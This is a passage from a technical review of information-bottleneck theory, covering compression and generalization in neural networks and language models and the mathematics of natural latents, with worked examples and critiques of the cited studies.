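For each architecture, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy on inputs left out of training, both averaged over the last 50 epochs. A rank correlation of 1 means the networks rank in the same order on both quantities, and −1 means they rank in opposite orders. If networks that compress more also generalize better, the correlation should be negative.

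They report 19 correlations. Twelve are significantly positive, four are significantly negative, and three are not significant at the 5% level. The results for the last hidden layer on the image datasets include the following:

| Hidden layers | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024-20-20-20-10 | −0.76 | −0.36 | Not tested |
| LeNet5 convolutions, then 120-84-10 | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.64 |
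| 50-10-10 | 0.38 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| 1,024-20-10-A-10 | 0.68 | 0.86 | Not tested |
| 1,024-20-10-A-10-20-10 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Not tested |

Here A is the width of a narrow layer, which ranged from 2 to 10 neurons. Varying this width makes the last two rows weaker evidence against the bottleneck theory than they seem. Two binary neurons can pass on at most 2 bits, and telling ten classes apart takes 3.3 bits. A network with A = 2 must therefore have both low information and low accuracy, which produces a positive correlation whatever the effect of compression during training.

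Four more of the positive correlations, from 0.50 to 0.60, come from the 12-bit task, but they are not independent because they come from four layers of the same networks. Two of these layers, with 8 and 10 neurons, are also too wide for a reliable estimate from the roughly 800 inputs used. Counting all 4,096 inputs, as Lorenzen and colleagues had done, would have avoided the estimation problem.

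Even without these results, the correlations have no consistent sign. In the table, the compressed networks did better when the earlier layers were wide and worse when the whole network was small. The reason may be that a large network starts with plenty of irrelevant detail to lose, while a small one soon starts to lose information it needs. Nothnagel and Geiger similarly explain that a layer can have a low I(X;T) because it has dropped irrelevant details or because the network is underfitting, meaning that it has not learned the task well. In the small FashionMNIST network, moderate weight decay raised both accuracy and I(X;T), and strong weight decay lowered both.

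### What is still unsettled

Training can make a layer lose information about its input, but this compression is not a general law of training. Exact counts on the 12-bit task and careful estimates for narrow binary layers both show it happening. The 8-bit ReLU networks show just as clearly that a network can learn without compression in its hidden layers. Geiger describes another example, by Nguyen and Choi, who trained binary networks with random neurons on the 12-bit task. I(X;T) only rose during training, even when they added a version of the bottleneck objective that rewards compression.

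Its use is harder to establish, partly because researchers can measure it reliably only in small layers. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) studied larger networks by making noise part of the network, which also keeps the information finite. They trained around 500 models with eight architectures on five datasets, including ones for image and text classification, and compared the models at the end of training.

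In one group, the networks learned how much noise to add, and a parameter set how strongly training rewarded compression. Networks rewarded less for compression were more accurate and kept more information about the input, even after subtracting what was relevant to the label. Some of the most compressed models were underfitting, which may account for much of this. In the other group, the networks multiplied each output by a random number around 1, and accuracy correlated only very weakly with the information they kept about the input.

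Adilova and colleagues also found that networks with tighter clusters usually had more information about the input, the reverse of what the noisy tanh networks of Goldfeld and colleagues would suggest. Strong noise can lower the information without tightening the clusters, and tight clusters can carry a lot of information if the noise is weak. The relationship changed sign between training settings. Adilova and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that generalization influences both clustering and information. Their information values are estimates for high-dimensional layers, and such estimates can depend heavily on the method.

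There is a theoretical reason not to expect a simple rule relating compression to generalization, because a layer can compress its input heavily and still only memorize. Consider a one-bit layer that gives the correct label for every training input and 0 for everything else. I(X;T) is at most 1 bit and the training accuracy is perfect, but the network has learned nothing about new inputs. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a published counterexample of this kind. The function that maps inputs to the layer stores the memorized labels, and I(X;T) doesn't measure how much that function depends on the training set.

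## Compression in language models and revised bottleneck theories

In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) dealt with memorizing layers of this kind by measuring the mapping that produces a layer as well as the layer itself. They derived a bound on the generalization gap, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data.

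### A bound with two terms

Shwartz-Ziv and others conjectured in 2019 that with n training examples the generalization gap is at most of order √(2^I(X;T)/n). A memorizing layer is a counterexample, because its gap stays large however small I(X;T) is.

Kawaguchi and colleagues first considered a layer fixed in advance, such as one trained on other data. Its generalization gap is at most roughly √((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n), where I(X;T|Y) is the number of bits T gives about the input when the label is already known. This equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y), so it counts only information irrelevant to the label. The bound also grows much more slowly with this information than the conjectured one, since ten irrelevant bits add 10 to the numerator instead of multiplying it by 1,024.

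In ordinary training the layer learns from the same examples. Write φ for the mapping from inputs to the layer and S for the training set. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is then at most of order

√( (I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n ).

If the labels are close to coin tosses, a memorizing φ stores about one bit per example. I(φ;S) is then at least about n, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

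The theorem assumes a bounded loss and finitely many possible inputs and mappings, which is reasonable on a digital computer. This makes the information finite, but it may still be constant. In the 2017 tanh network, I(X;T|Y) is about 11 bits in every layer and at every epoch for almost all weights, so the first term doesn't change during training unless someone rounds the activations. Kawaguchi and colleagues allow any binning but add a penalty of twice the largest change in loss that the rounding can cause. Wider bins lower the information and raise the penalty. This is a good answer to the complaint that the choice of bins is arbitrary.

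They also trained 540 residual networks (deep convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) on CIFAR-10. The sum of the two terms, taken at the layer where it was smallest, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gap in loss. For information about the input alone, averaged over layers, the rank correlation was 0.85. The linear correlation was 0.85 for the sum and 0.72 for the best measure based on the input alone. These estimates again relied on noise that the networks themselves didn't have.

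*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) argues that the stated rate does not follow from the theorem, and that the bound really depends on the entropies H(T|Y) and H(φ). For a deterministic layer, H(T|Y) and I(X;T|Y) are equal. But H(φ) also includes the randomness of the initial weights and of the order of the examples, which could be far larger than what φ has learned from the data.

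Even if the bound holds as stated, it supports a weaker claim than the 2017 one. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the bottleneck is one way to limit the gap, but not a necessary one. The theorem also does not show whether ordinary training compresses anything.

### Language models as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, say that it does, in networks much larger than those of 2017. They followed the OLMo2 language models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) through training, using checkpoints, which are copies the developers saved along the way. They also measured finished open-weight models, 75 in the largest comparison.

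A language model reads a text as tokens and predicts the next one. At each layer it represents every token by an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers that also reflects the preceding text. Conklin and colleagues take these embeddings as T. X is the current token, alone or with one to three tokens before it, and Y is the same number of tokens that follow. Ideally X would be all the text so far and Y all the text that follows, but most long stretches of text occur only once. The data are 10,000 texts from C4, a large web crawl, each cut off at 512 tokens.

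They estimate the information in four steps:

1. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Draw 100 random directions, and split each embedding into shares among them, with the largest shares going to the nearest directions.
3. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Do the same for each value of X separately, and subtract the average of these entropies, weighted by how common each value is.

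They then average over the layers and divide by the logarithm of 100, which puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

This quantity is always finite. It is the mutual information between X and a noisy readout of the embedding that selects one of 100 directions, so it cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The highest value for the current token in any of the finished models was 0.15 of this maximum, or about 1 bit. A fall in the estimate means that embeddings of different tokens have come to point in more similar directions, which is again a kind of clustering. It does not establish that the model has lost the information, because the noise is only in the readout and the model's next layer receives the exact embedding.

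### Two phases, for some models

In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about both input and output rose at first. Information about the input then fell, at about the time the loss began to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but did not properly complete the second. Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models have difficulty compressing the input.

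Model size can't be the whole explanation. In the older Pythia family, the model with 1.4 billion parameters showed both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still in the expansion phase late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. The paper suggests that compression depends on the size of the model relative to the complexity of its data, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough. This explanation is plausible but rests on a handful of models.

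When X and Y are three or four tokens long, the second phase looks different from the theory, because information about the output falls along with information about the input. The loss is still slowly improving at this point, and a lower loss raises the minimum information that the last layer must carry about the next token. The measured fall must therefore come from other layers, from tokens further ahead, or from the coarseness of the readout. Another explanation, from Conklin and colleagues, is that preceding and following text come from nearly the same distribution, so they are hard to compress separately.

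They checked that the two phases in the 7-billion-parameter model still appear with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other sets of texts. These checks vary the settings of one estimator rather than testing a different one. The 2017 binning would be impractical here. By their account, it needs a separate entry for every bin of every number, or 8.4 billion entries for a single text in the largest OLMo2 model with 50 bins. They could still have tested the new estimator on a small quantized network, where an exact count is available.

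The number of training phases clearly depends on what one measures, as it did for small networks. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the effective rank of embeddings (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary substantially) in OLMo and Pythia models and found three phases. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* uses a matrix-based entropy and describes repeated cycles of memorization and compression. Neither result contradicts the finding of two phases, because that finding used a different measure.

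### How close is the bound?

Conklin and colleagues report that models from several families all end up near the information bottleneck bound. The bound they use is the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), which they acknowledge is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. They could compute the curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They call the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) a model's optimality.

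The difference matters because an optimal representation can have a low ratio. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. Keeping X exactly gives I(X;T) = 1 bit and I(T;Y) = 0.53 bits, which is all the information X contains about Y. This representation is on the bottleneck curve, but its ratio is only 0.53. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the curve follows the diagonal, where the ratio is 1, when the input determines the label. That result doesn't cover next-token prediction, because a token does not determine the next one.

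A second problem is that the line isn't a limit for the quantities they measured. The data processing inequality requires T to depend on Y only through X, but X is at most four tokens, and the embedding also depends on everything before them. If each text alternated between two randomly chosen tokens, a model could store only the previous token, which is also the next one. It would have full information about Y and none about the current token, so its ratio would be infinite. Some of the four-token estimates do appear to cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

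Sparse data can also push the ratio toward 1. If a sequence occurs only once in the sample, its estimate uses a single embedding. When nearly every X and every Y is unique, the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) become equal whatever the model has learned. Conklin and colleagues found that models come closer to the line as X and Y get longer, and longer sequences repeat less often. They consider the estimates reliable up to three tokens because they stabilize after about 5,000 texts. But the comparison of model sizes uses three-token sequences, so sparse data may still account for some of the models' closeness to the line.

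### Does compression predict performance?

For 47 models from six families, Conklin and colleagues compared the estimates for single tokens with the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They report these rank correlations:

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
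| Ratio of the two ("optimality") | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The models that retained less about the current token tended to do better. The ratio did not predict instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07.

Larger models usually score higher, and the OLMo2 results suggest that size also affects the ratio. In their plots, Conklin and colleagues include partial correlations that hold the number of parameters fixed, but they do not discuss them. A correlation of 0.52 would fall to 0.43 after controlling for size if size correlated at 0.4 with both the ratio and the scores, and to 0.06 if it correlated at 0.7 with both. Controlling for size would not remove differences in the amount and quality of training data. Models from one family often share both, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent models would.

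The strongest predictor in the table measures how well the embeddings distinguish answers people preferred from answers they rejected, rather than compression. The preferred answers in this dataset are often more correct, so a model that separates the two well has already shown some of the ability that the benchmarks test.

Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, explains the idea by describing how tens of terabytes of text are shrunk into a model of some gigabytes. This is compression of the training set into the weights, which falls under the I(φ;S) term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound. The experiments instead measured what embeddings retain about the model's current input text. A model could do either kind of compression without the other, so evidence for the second kind doesn't confirm the first.

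### Redefining compression through synergy

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) responds to the ReLU results by changing the quantity that should fall. Its theory is based on synergy, the predictive power that inputs have only in combination. The usual example is the exclusive or (XOR) of two independent fair bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Either bit alone gives no information about the result, but together they determine it.

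They define the synergy of N input features as

Syn(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y) ],

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. For XOR this is 1 bit. If Y copies the first of two independent bits, it is 0. If the two inputs are identical and Y copies them, it is −1, because the information is redundant.

In the new objective, a network with output Ŷ should

maximize I(Ŷ;Y) − (1/2βN) Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q) ].

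Q represents combinations of output and label, weighted toward those that occur together more often than chance. The sum replaces I(X;T) on the horizontal axis of the information plane. The sum is low when neither a single feature nor the set of remaining features carries much information about correct outputs.

Westphal and colleagues used binned estimates to compare networks with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish activations. The old quantity fell only with tanh, while the new one fell with all five. The new one also fell in residual networks on CIFAR-10. In BERT, an older language model, the phases were clear only when the model was first trained for three epochs on random labels and then trained on the correct ones. The plots scale each axis to run from 0 to 1, so a small fall can look as large as a big one.

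According to the 2017 theory, hidden layers discard information about the input. In the revised theory, whose objective doesn't include hidden layers, a network's output comes to depend on its input features jointly. A network could satisfy either claim without the other, so the new claim does not rescue the old one. The revised theory keeps the name, the two phases and the plot, but it no longer involves comparing successive layers, and the 1999 formula for an optimal representation doesn't apply to it.

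Westphal and colleagues prove that, assuming perfect training accuracy, the old objective can never exceed the new one. They infer that optimizing the old objective also optimizes the new one. This doesn't follow, because raising a lower bound on a quantity need not raise the quantity itself. Perfect accuracy also makes Q, Ŷ and Y coincide, so the new sum depends only on the data. It is then the same for every network that fits the training set, so it cannot explain why some of them generalize better.

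Their argument that synergy helps generalization is also incomplete. They compare functions of an input and some noise that carry equal total information, and favour the more synergistic one because its output reveals less about the input and the noise separately. But the XOR of a label bit and a random bit is as synergistic as possible and useless for predicting the label. They also report a correlation of −0.79 between a measure of synergy and the generalization gap in residual networks of eight different depths, but depth may have affected both.

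The new quantity is finite for a classifier, since it cannot exceed the entropy of Q, but it is hard to estimate. The CIFAR-10 estimate used 5,000 images, each reduced to 50 numbers that were sorted into 30 bins. Even with one number removed, almost every image probably still had its own combination of bins. In that case the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) equals the entropy of Q, and a fall in the estimate may mean only that the outputs have gathered into fewer bins.

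The results also depended on the estimator. With kernel density estimates, the new quantity still fell for all five activation functions, but the old one no longer fell even for tanh. With a third method, both often fell, but the new one frequently rose again later. Neither alternative estimator gave interpretable results for the residual networks. Westphal and colleagues consider the agreement between methods strong support, which seems too generous outside the small networks.

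### Recovering a layer's input

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* avoids estimating mutual information and asks how well a decoder can reconstruct what a layer received from what it put out. The study covers every main convolutional layer in nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, plus four trained on smaller images. A convolutional layer reads its input in small patches. For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear decoder to patches from 40,000 images and tested it on 8,000 others. Recoverability is

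R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches),

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average patch.

Counting only layers that read more than one position at a time, the first layer's input was almost perfectly recoverable in seven of the nine ImageNet networks, while the last layer's recoverability was only 0.1 to 0.4. Depth was not the best predictor, however. What mattered more consistently was the number of directions needed to capture 98% of the variation in the patches, divided by the number of channels in the layer's output. Four layers of one network had identical dimensions but differed in this ratio:

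| Directions per output channel | Recoverability |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

The study also compared each trained layer with a randomly weighted layer of the same shape, given the same patches. This separates the effect of a layer's learned weights from that of its architecture. Averaged over layers, the trained weights changed recoverability by between −0.103 and +0.039. The change was negative in 10 of the 13 networks, but in three of those 10 it was smaller than 0.01, which is about how much the choice of decoder changes the result. So most of the loss at a given layer comes from its shape and its input, and the learned weights usually add little.

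Recoverability describes one layer at a time, so it does not show how much of the original image remains. The last layer's input was easier to reconstruct in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than in those trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred (0.98 against 0.75 for one design). The average difference was nearly the same when the layers had random weights. The deep layers in the ten-class networks probably received simpler inputs, which contained less information to lose.

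Recoverability can also disagree with mutual information. The researchers tested this on patches modelled as normally distributed, with noise added to the layer's output, because both quantities then have exact formulas. In three of the four layers they examined, trained filters carried less mutual information about the patches than random filters at every noise level. In one layer, trained filters carried 206 bits and random filters 261 at the lowest noise level. But in two of these three layers, the patches could be reconstructed better from the trained filters when the noise was low. Mutual information includes every direction in which the patches vary, however faintly, whereas R² gives more weight to the directions with the most variation. A trained layer can therefore drop faint detail and keep the strong patterns, which lowers its mutual information and raises its recoverability.

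## Natural latents: the definitions and the translation theorem

A decoder that rebuilds a layer's input from its output tests whether one set of variables determines another. Wentworth and Lorell ask the same question about the concepts in two models of the world. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models make the same predictions, but each uses its own latents to explain the observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

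Agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee this. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the point that two theories can agree on everything testable and still have completely different internal structures. But in practice people understand each other, and babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell take this as evidence that concepts often match, and they look for conditions that would guarantee a match.

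The translation theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, divide some of their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of values. They may disagree about everything else. Each agent's latent must also account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, which is what people usually want from a latent in a model.

### Mediation and redundancy

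That last requirement is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is known:

p(x₁, x₂ | λ) = p(x₁|λ) · p(x₂|λ).

The approximation error is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and one with this form. For two observables, this error equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share once Λ is known.

Redundancy means that each part alone determines the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The approximation error is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂). A natural latent satisfies both redundancy and mediation.

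Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one chunk of the gas, and let X₂ be the same for another, well-separated chunk. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Chaotic motion wipes out nearly every other connection between the chunks, so mediation also holds approximately.

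We can calculate exact values in a smaller example. Let X₁ and X₂ each be a string of five fair bits. The first two bits are the same in both strings, and all other bits are independent.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 2 | 0 |
| The first shared bit | 1 | 0 |
| Both shared bits | 0 | 0 |
| All of X₁ | 0 | 3 |
| All of X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 3 |

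Latents with too little information fail mediation, and latents with too much fail redundancy. Only the pair of shared bits satisfies both.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latents that may be different: a mediator Λ with error ε_m, and a variable R with redundancy error ε_r. It gives the bound

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_m + 2ε_r.

In the exact case, both errors are zero and R is a function of Λ. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ share information only through Λ, so if R can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, Λ must determine R.

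Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but for two observables a few lines of algebra are enough. Start with the uncertainty about R that remains once Λ is known, and split it into the part that X₁ would resolve and the part that it wouldn't:

H(R|Λ) = I(R;X₁|Λ) + H(R|Λ,X₁).

The last term is at most H(R|X₁), because extra knowledge never raises entropy on average. For the other term, note that R and X₂ together give at least as much information about X₁ as R alone:

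I(R;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(R;X₁|Λ,X₂).

The final term here is at most H(R|X₂), since X₁ can't supply more bits about R than are missing. Putting the pieces together,

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂),

which is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

Alice's model has no variable for Bob's latent, and Bob's has none for hers, so it isn't obvious what joint distribution the two latents have. But each term on the right side of the bound involves only one latent, together with the observables, so the bound holds for every joint distribution consistent with both models.

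### Translation between agents

Now suppose Alice's latent is natural. It is then redundant, so every mediator determines it. Since Bob's latent is a mediator, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, which answers the original question in one direction.

A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every mediator determines it. Since it is a mediator itself, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable too. An exact natural latent is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂, and of X₂ for X₁. Two exact natural latents over the same observables determine each other and can differ only in their labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If two approximate natural latents each have mediation error at most ε_m and redundancy error at most ε_r, each leaves at most ε_m + 2ε_r bits of uncertainty about the other.

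For the converse, X₁ is itself a mediator, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can reveal nothing more about it. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason, so Bob may use either one as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every Bob, her latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The argument also works approximately. If every latent Bob is permitted to choose leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, her redundancy error is at most δ.

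The converse relies on an extreme case in which Bob's "latent" is a copy of half the raw data. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". If there were a reason to exclude such copies, a weaker condition might be enough for Alice. The extreme case also shows that the existence of a translation function guarantees little, because translating Bob's latent here just means computing Alice's concept from the data.

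They suggest two uses for the theorem. First, people who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those latents. The theorem ensures that a translation exists, though they still have to find out which words go with which latents. Second, a scientist can use the theorem to protect concepts against future changes of theory, because any later theory that makes the same predictions about two parts of the world, and explains all the dependence between them, must have latents that determine the old natural latent.

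The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is stricter than it may look, a weakness discussed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024). Suppose Alice is certain that X₁ and X₂ are the same random string of a million bits, so the string is an exact natural latent. Bob agrees, except that he gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the strings being unrelated. The KL divergence of his distribution from hers is only 0.0014 bits. But under Bob's distribution, someone who sees X₂ still lacks about 1,000 bits about X₁ on average, so the redundancy error of Alice's latent rises from zero to about 1,000 bits. That is only a thousandth of the string's length, so whether it matters depends on what the latent is for.

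### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell use a biased coin to see how tight the bound is. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias and R is the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines it except when the bias is close to one half. The number of heads in one batch has a known distribution given the number in the other, so summing over all 1,001² pairs of counts gives H(R|X₂) = 0.058 bits.

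A rough estimate agrees. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The bias lies within 0.03 of one half with probability 0.06, and when it does, about 1 bit is missing.

With ε_m = 0 and ε_r = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave a better bound as an exercise. It follows from the algebra above, which keeps the two redundancy terms separate and gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true value of H(R|Λ) is about 0.041 bits. The 0.058 figure is larger by a factor of √2 because the second batch gives only an estimate of the bias, which has its own sampling error.

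For a variable with two values, the probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the number of missing bits. With 0.12 bits missing, someone who knows the bias would therefore guess the median wrongly at most 6% of the time. The actual rate is about 1.3%.

### When natural latents exist

The median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent, because the two batches remain strongly dependent once it is known. Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value.

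The joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ can be written as a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. An exact natural latent exists if the rows and columns can be sorted so that all the probability falls into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. The August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that the latent is the label of the block. If every combination of values has nonzero probability, there is only one block. The only redundant variable is then a constant, which mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. Real measurements usually have some noise, so the natural latents of practical interest are approximate.

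An approximate natural latent can have small errors and still be uninteresting, so a useful one has to do much better than trivial latents. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that some trivial latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), while a copy of X₁ has no mediation error and a redundancy error of H(X₁|X₂). When X₁ and X₂ are single flips of Carol's coin, they share only 0.08 bits, so even a constant is a natural latent to within 0.08 bits.

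Wentworth and Lorell's other examples include systems that mix fast and slow changes. After such a system has run for long enough, the fast part of its state is effectively random, while the slow part has almost certainly stayed the same. The slow part is then an approximate natural latent between the early and late states.

The definitions also extend to more than two observables, but the bounds can get worse. Take 1,000 rolls of a biased die, with each roll as a separate observable. A single roll gives almost no information about the bias, so redundancy fails badly. A weaker condition requires only that any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate. If 999 rolls leave ε bits of uncertainty about R, and the rolls are independent given Λ, then repeating the argument above roll by roll gives a bound of 1,000ε.

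Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500. A smaller batch gives a less precise estimate, which raises the redundancy error by a factor of about 1.4 if R is a coarse description of the bias. But the bound now has only two redundancy terms, so it drops from 1,000ε to about 2.8ε. The drawback is that Alice and Bob have to agree on a grouping.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

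The bias of a coin is awkward for the redundancy condition, even with large batches. It is a continuous quantity, so no finite number of flips determines it exactly, and H(Λ|X₁) is infinite. Rounding the bias makes the error finite but weakens mediation. These are approximate values for Carol's two batches, which share about 3.9 bits:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
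|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| The bias, in 2 equal intervals | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| The bias, in 10 equal intervals | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| The bias, in 100 equal intervals | Under 0.05 | 2.3 |
| The exact bias | 0 | Infinite |

The best compromise has about 13 intervals, for which ε_m + 2ε_r is 1.5 bits. If two agents each had a latent this good, each agent could therefore be missing up to 1.5 of the 3.7 bits needed to specify the other's latent as one of 13 intervals. Larger batches allow finer intervals, so the latent carries more information, but the best total error stays at about 1.5 bits.

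Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser condition that avoids rounding. A stochastic natural latent must still mediate, but redundancy only requires each part to give about as much information about the latent as both parts together. The redundancy errors are I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁). When the latent is the exact bias, both are about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate by a factor of √2.

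The drawback is that a stochastic latent can include irrelevant noise. If the bias is a stochastic natural latent, so is the bias together with the result of an unrelated coin toss, and nothing in Bob's model has to determine that toss. Two stochastic natural latents carry the same information about the observables, but neither has to be a function of the other. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell therefore asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. The September version uses a stronger requirement, that one agent's latents be a function of the other's.

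The stronger condition, that the observables must determine the latent, comes from the 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. This condition rules out irrelevant noise, shortens the proofs and improves the bounds. Wentworth and Lorell already knew that it gave a cleaner theory, but they had held off using it because they worried that it would apply to too few real cases.

They switched in 2025 because they thought they had proved that switching would lose nothing. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. The proof replaced the original latent with a new one, sampled from the original's distribution given only one of the observables. It relied on an earlier result that this replacement keeps the redundancy errors small.

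That result was wrong. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof before finding the flaw, and the counterexamples showed that the step can multiply the error without limit. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, October 2025) proved a version of the step for a different measure of error, but this did not settle the original conjecture. Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In their numerical searches over small distributions, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

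A proof that they were right appeared in August 2026, found with the help of language models and verified by the proof checker Lean. It shows that the total error grows by at most a factor of 1,771, and later proofs reduced this to 96. Even a factor of 96 is too large to be of much use for the coin. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant has a total error of only 3.9 bits. The bound is useful only when the stochastic errors are very small compared with the information the observables share.

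The translation theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture, because it assumes a deterministic natural latent. The new proof gives some assurance that this assumption isn't too narrow. It may also help with experiments, since the stochastic conditions are easier to test in data. Researchers can test them by looking for three variables where each mediates between the other two.

### Would trained systems represent natural latents?

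The theorem takes Alice's and Bob's models as given. It contains no learning algorithm and doesn't imply that either agent will have a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell do expect many kinds of trained or evolved systems to use natural latents where they exist. They give two informal arguments for this, but write that the question wasn't the main focus of their paper.

One argument supposes that a system has to predict X₂ from X₁, but can pass only a limited amount of information from the part that observes to the part that predicts. It would benefit from sending the smallest summary of X₁ that keeps everything relevant to X₂, which is the natural latent if one exists. This is very close to the information bottleneck with X₂ as the target. The argument requires a real limit on bandwidth, but an ordinary tanh layer can pass on everything it receives.

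The argument also assumes that the system needs to predict everything about X₂. In the example with five-bit strings, a system that only has to report the first shared bit needs just one bit, half of the natural latent. A broad task such as predicting text may come closer to meeting this assumption than sorting images into ten classes.

The other argument, from robustness, is that a system that must keep working when some of its inputs are missing or misleading should rely on quantities it can recover from many different inputs. Any such quantity is a function of the natural latent. But a constant is also perfectly robust, even though it carries no information. Robustness alone therefore favours variables with no more information than the natural latent, and the system needs another reason, such as having to make good predictions, to keep all of that information.

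## Do the bottleneck's measurement problems apply to natural latents?

The bandwidth argument for natural latents treats one observable as an input and the other as a target, as the information bottleneck does. In that setting, the two errors of a natural latent are distances in the information plane, which makes it possible to check whether the bottleneck's measurement problems also affect natural latents. The derivations and worked numbers below are original unless credited to a source.

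### Both errors are distances

Let X₁ be the input, X₂ the target, and Λ a latent that is a function of X₁. In the information plane, Λ has horizontal coordinate I(X₁;Λ), which equals H(Λ), and vertical coordinate I(Λ;X₂).

Since X₁ determines Λ, the redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains when only X₂ is known:

H(Λ|X₂) = H(Λ) − I(Λ;X₂) = I(X₁;Λ) − I(Λ;X₂).

This is how far Λ lies below the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal.

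For mediation, split the information that X₁ and X₂ share into the part that Λ carries and the part that remains once Λ is known:

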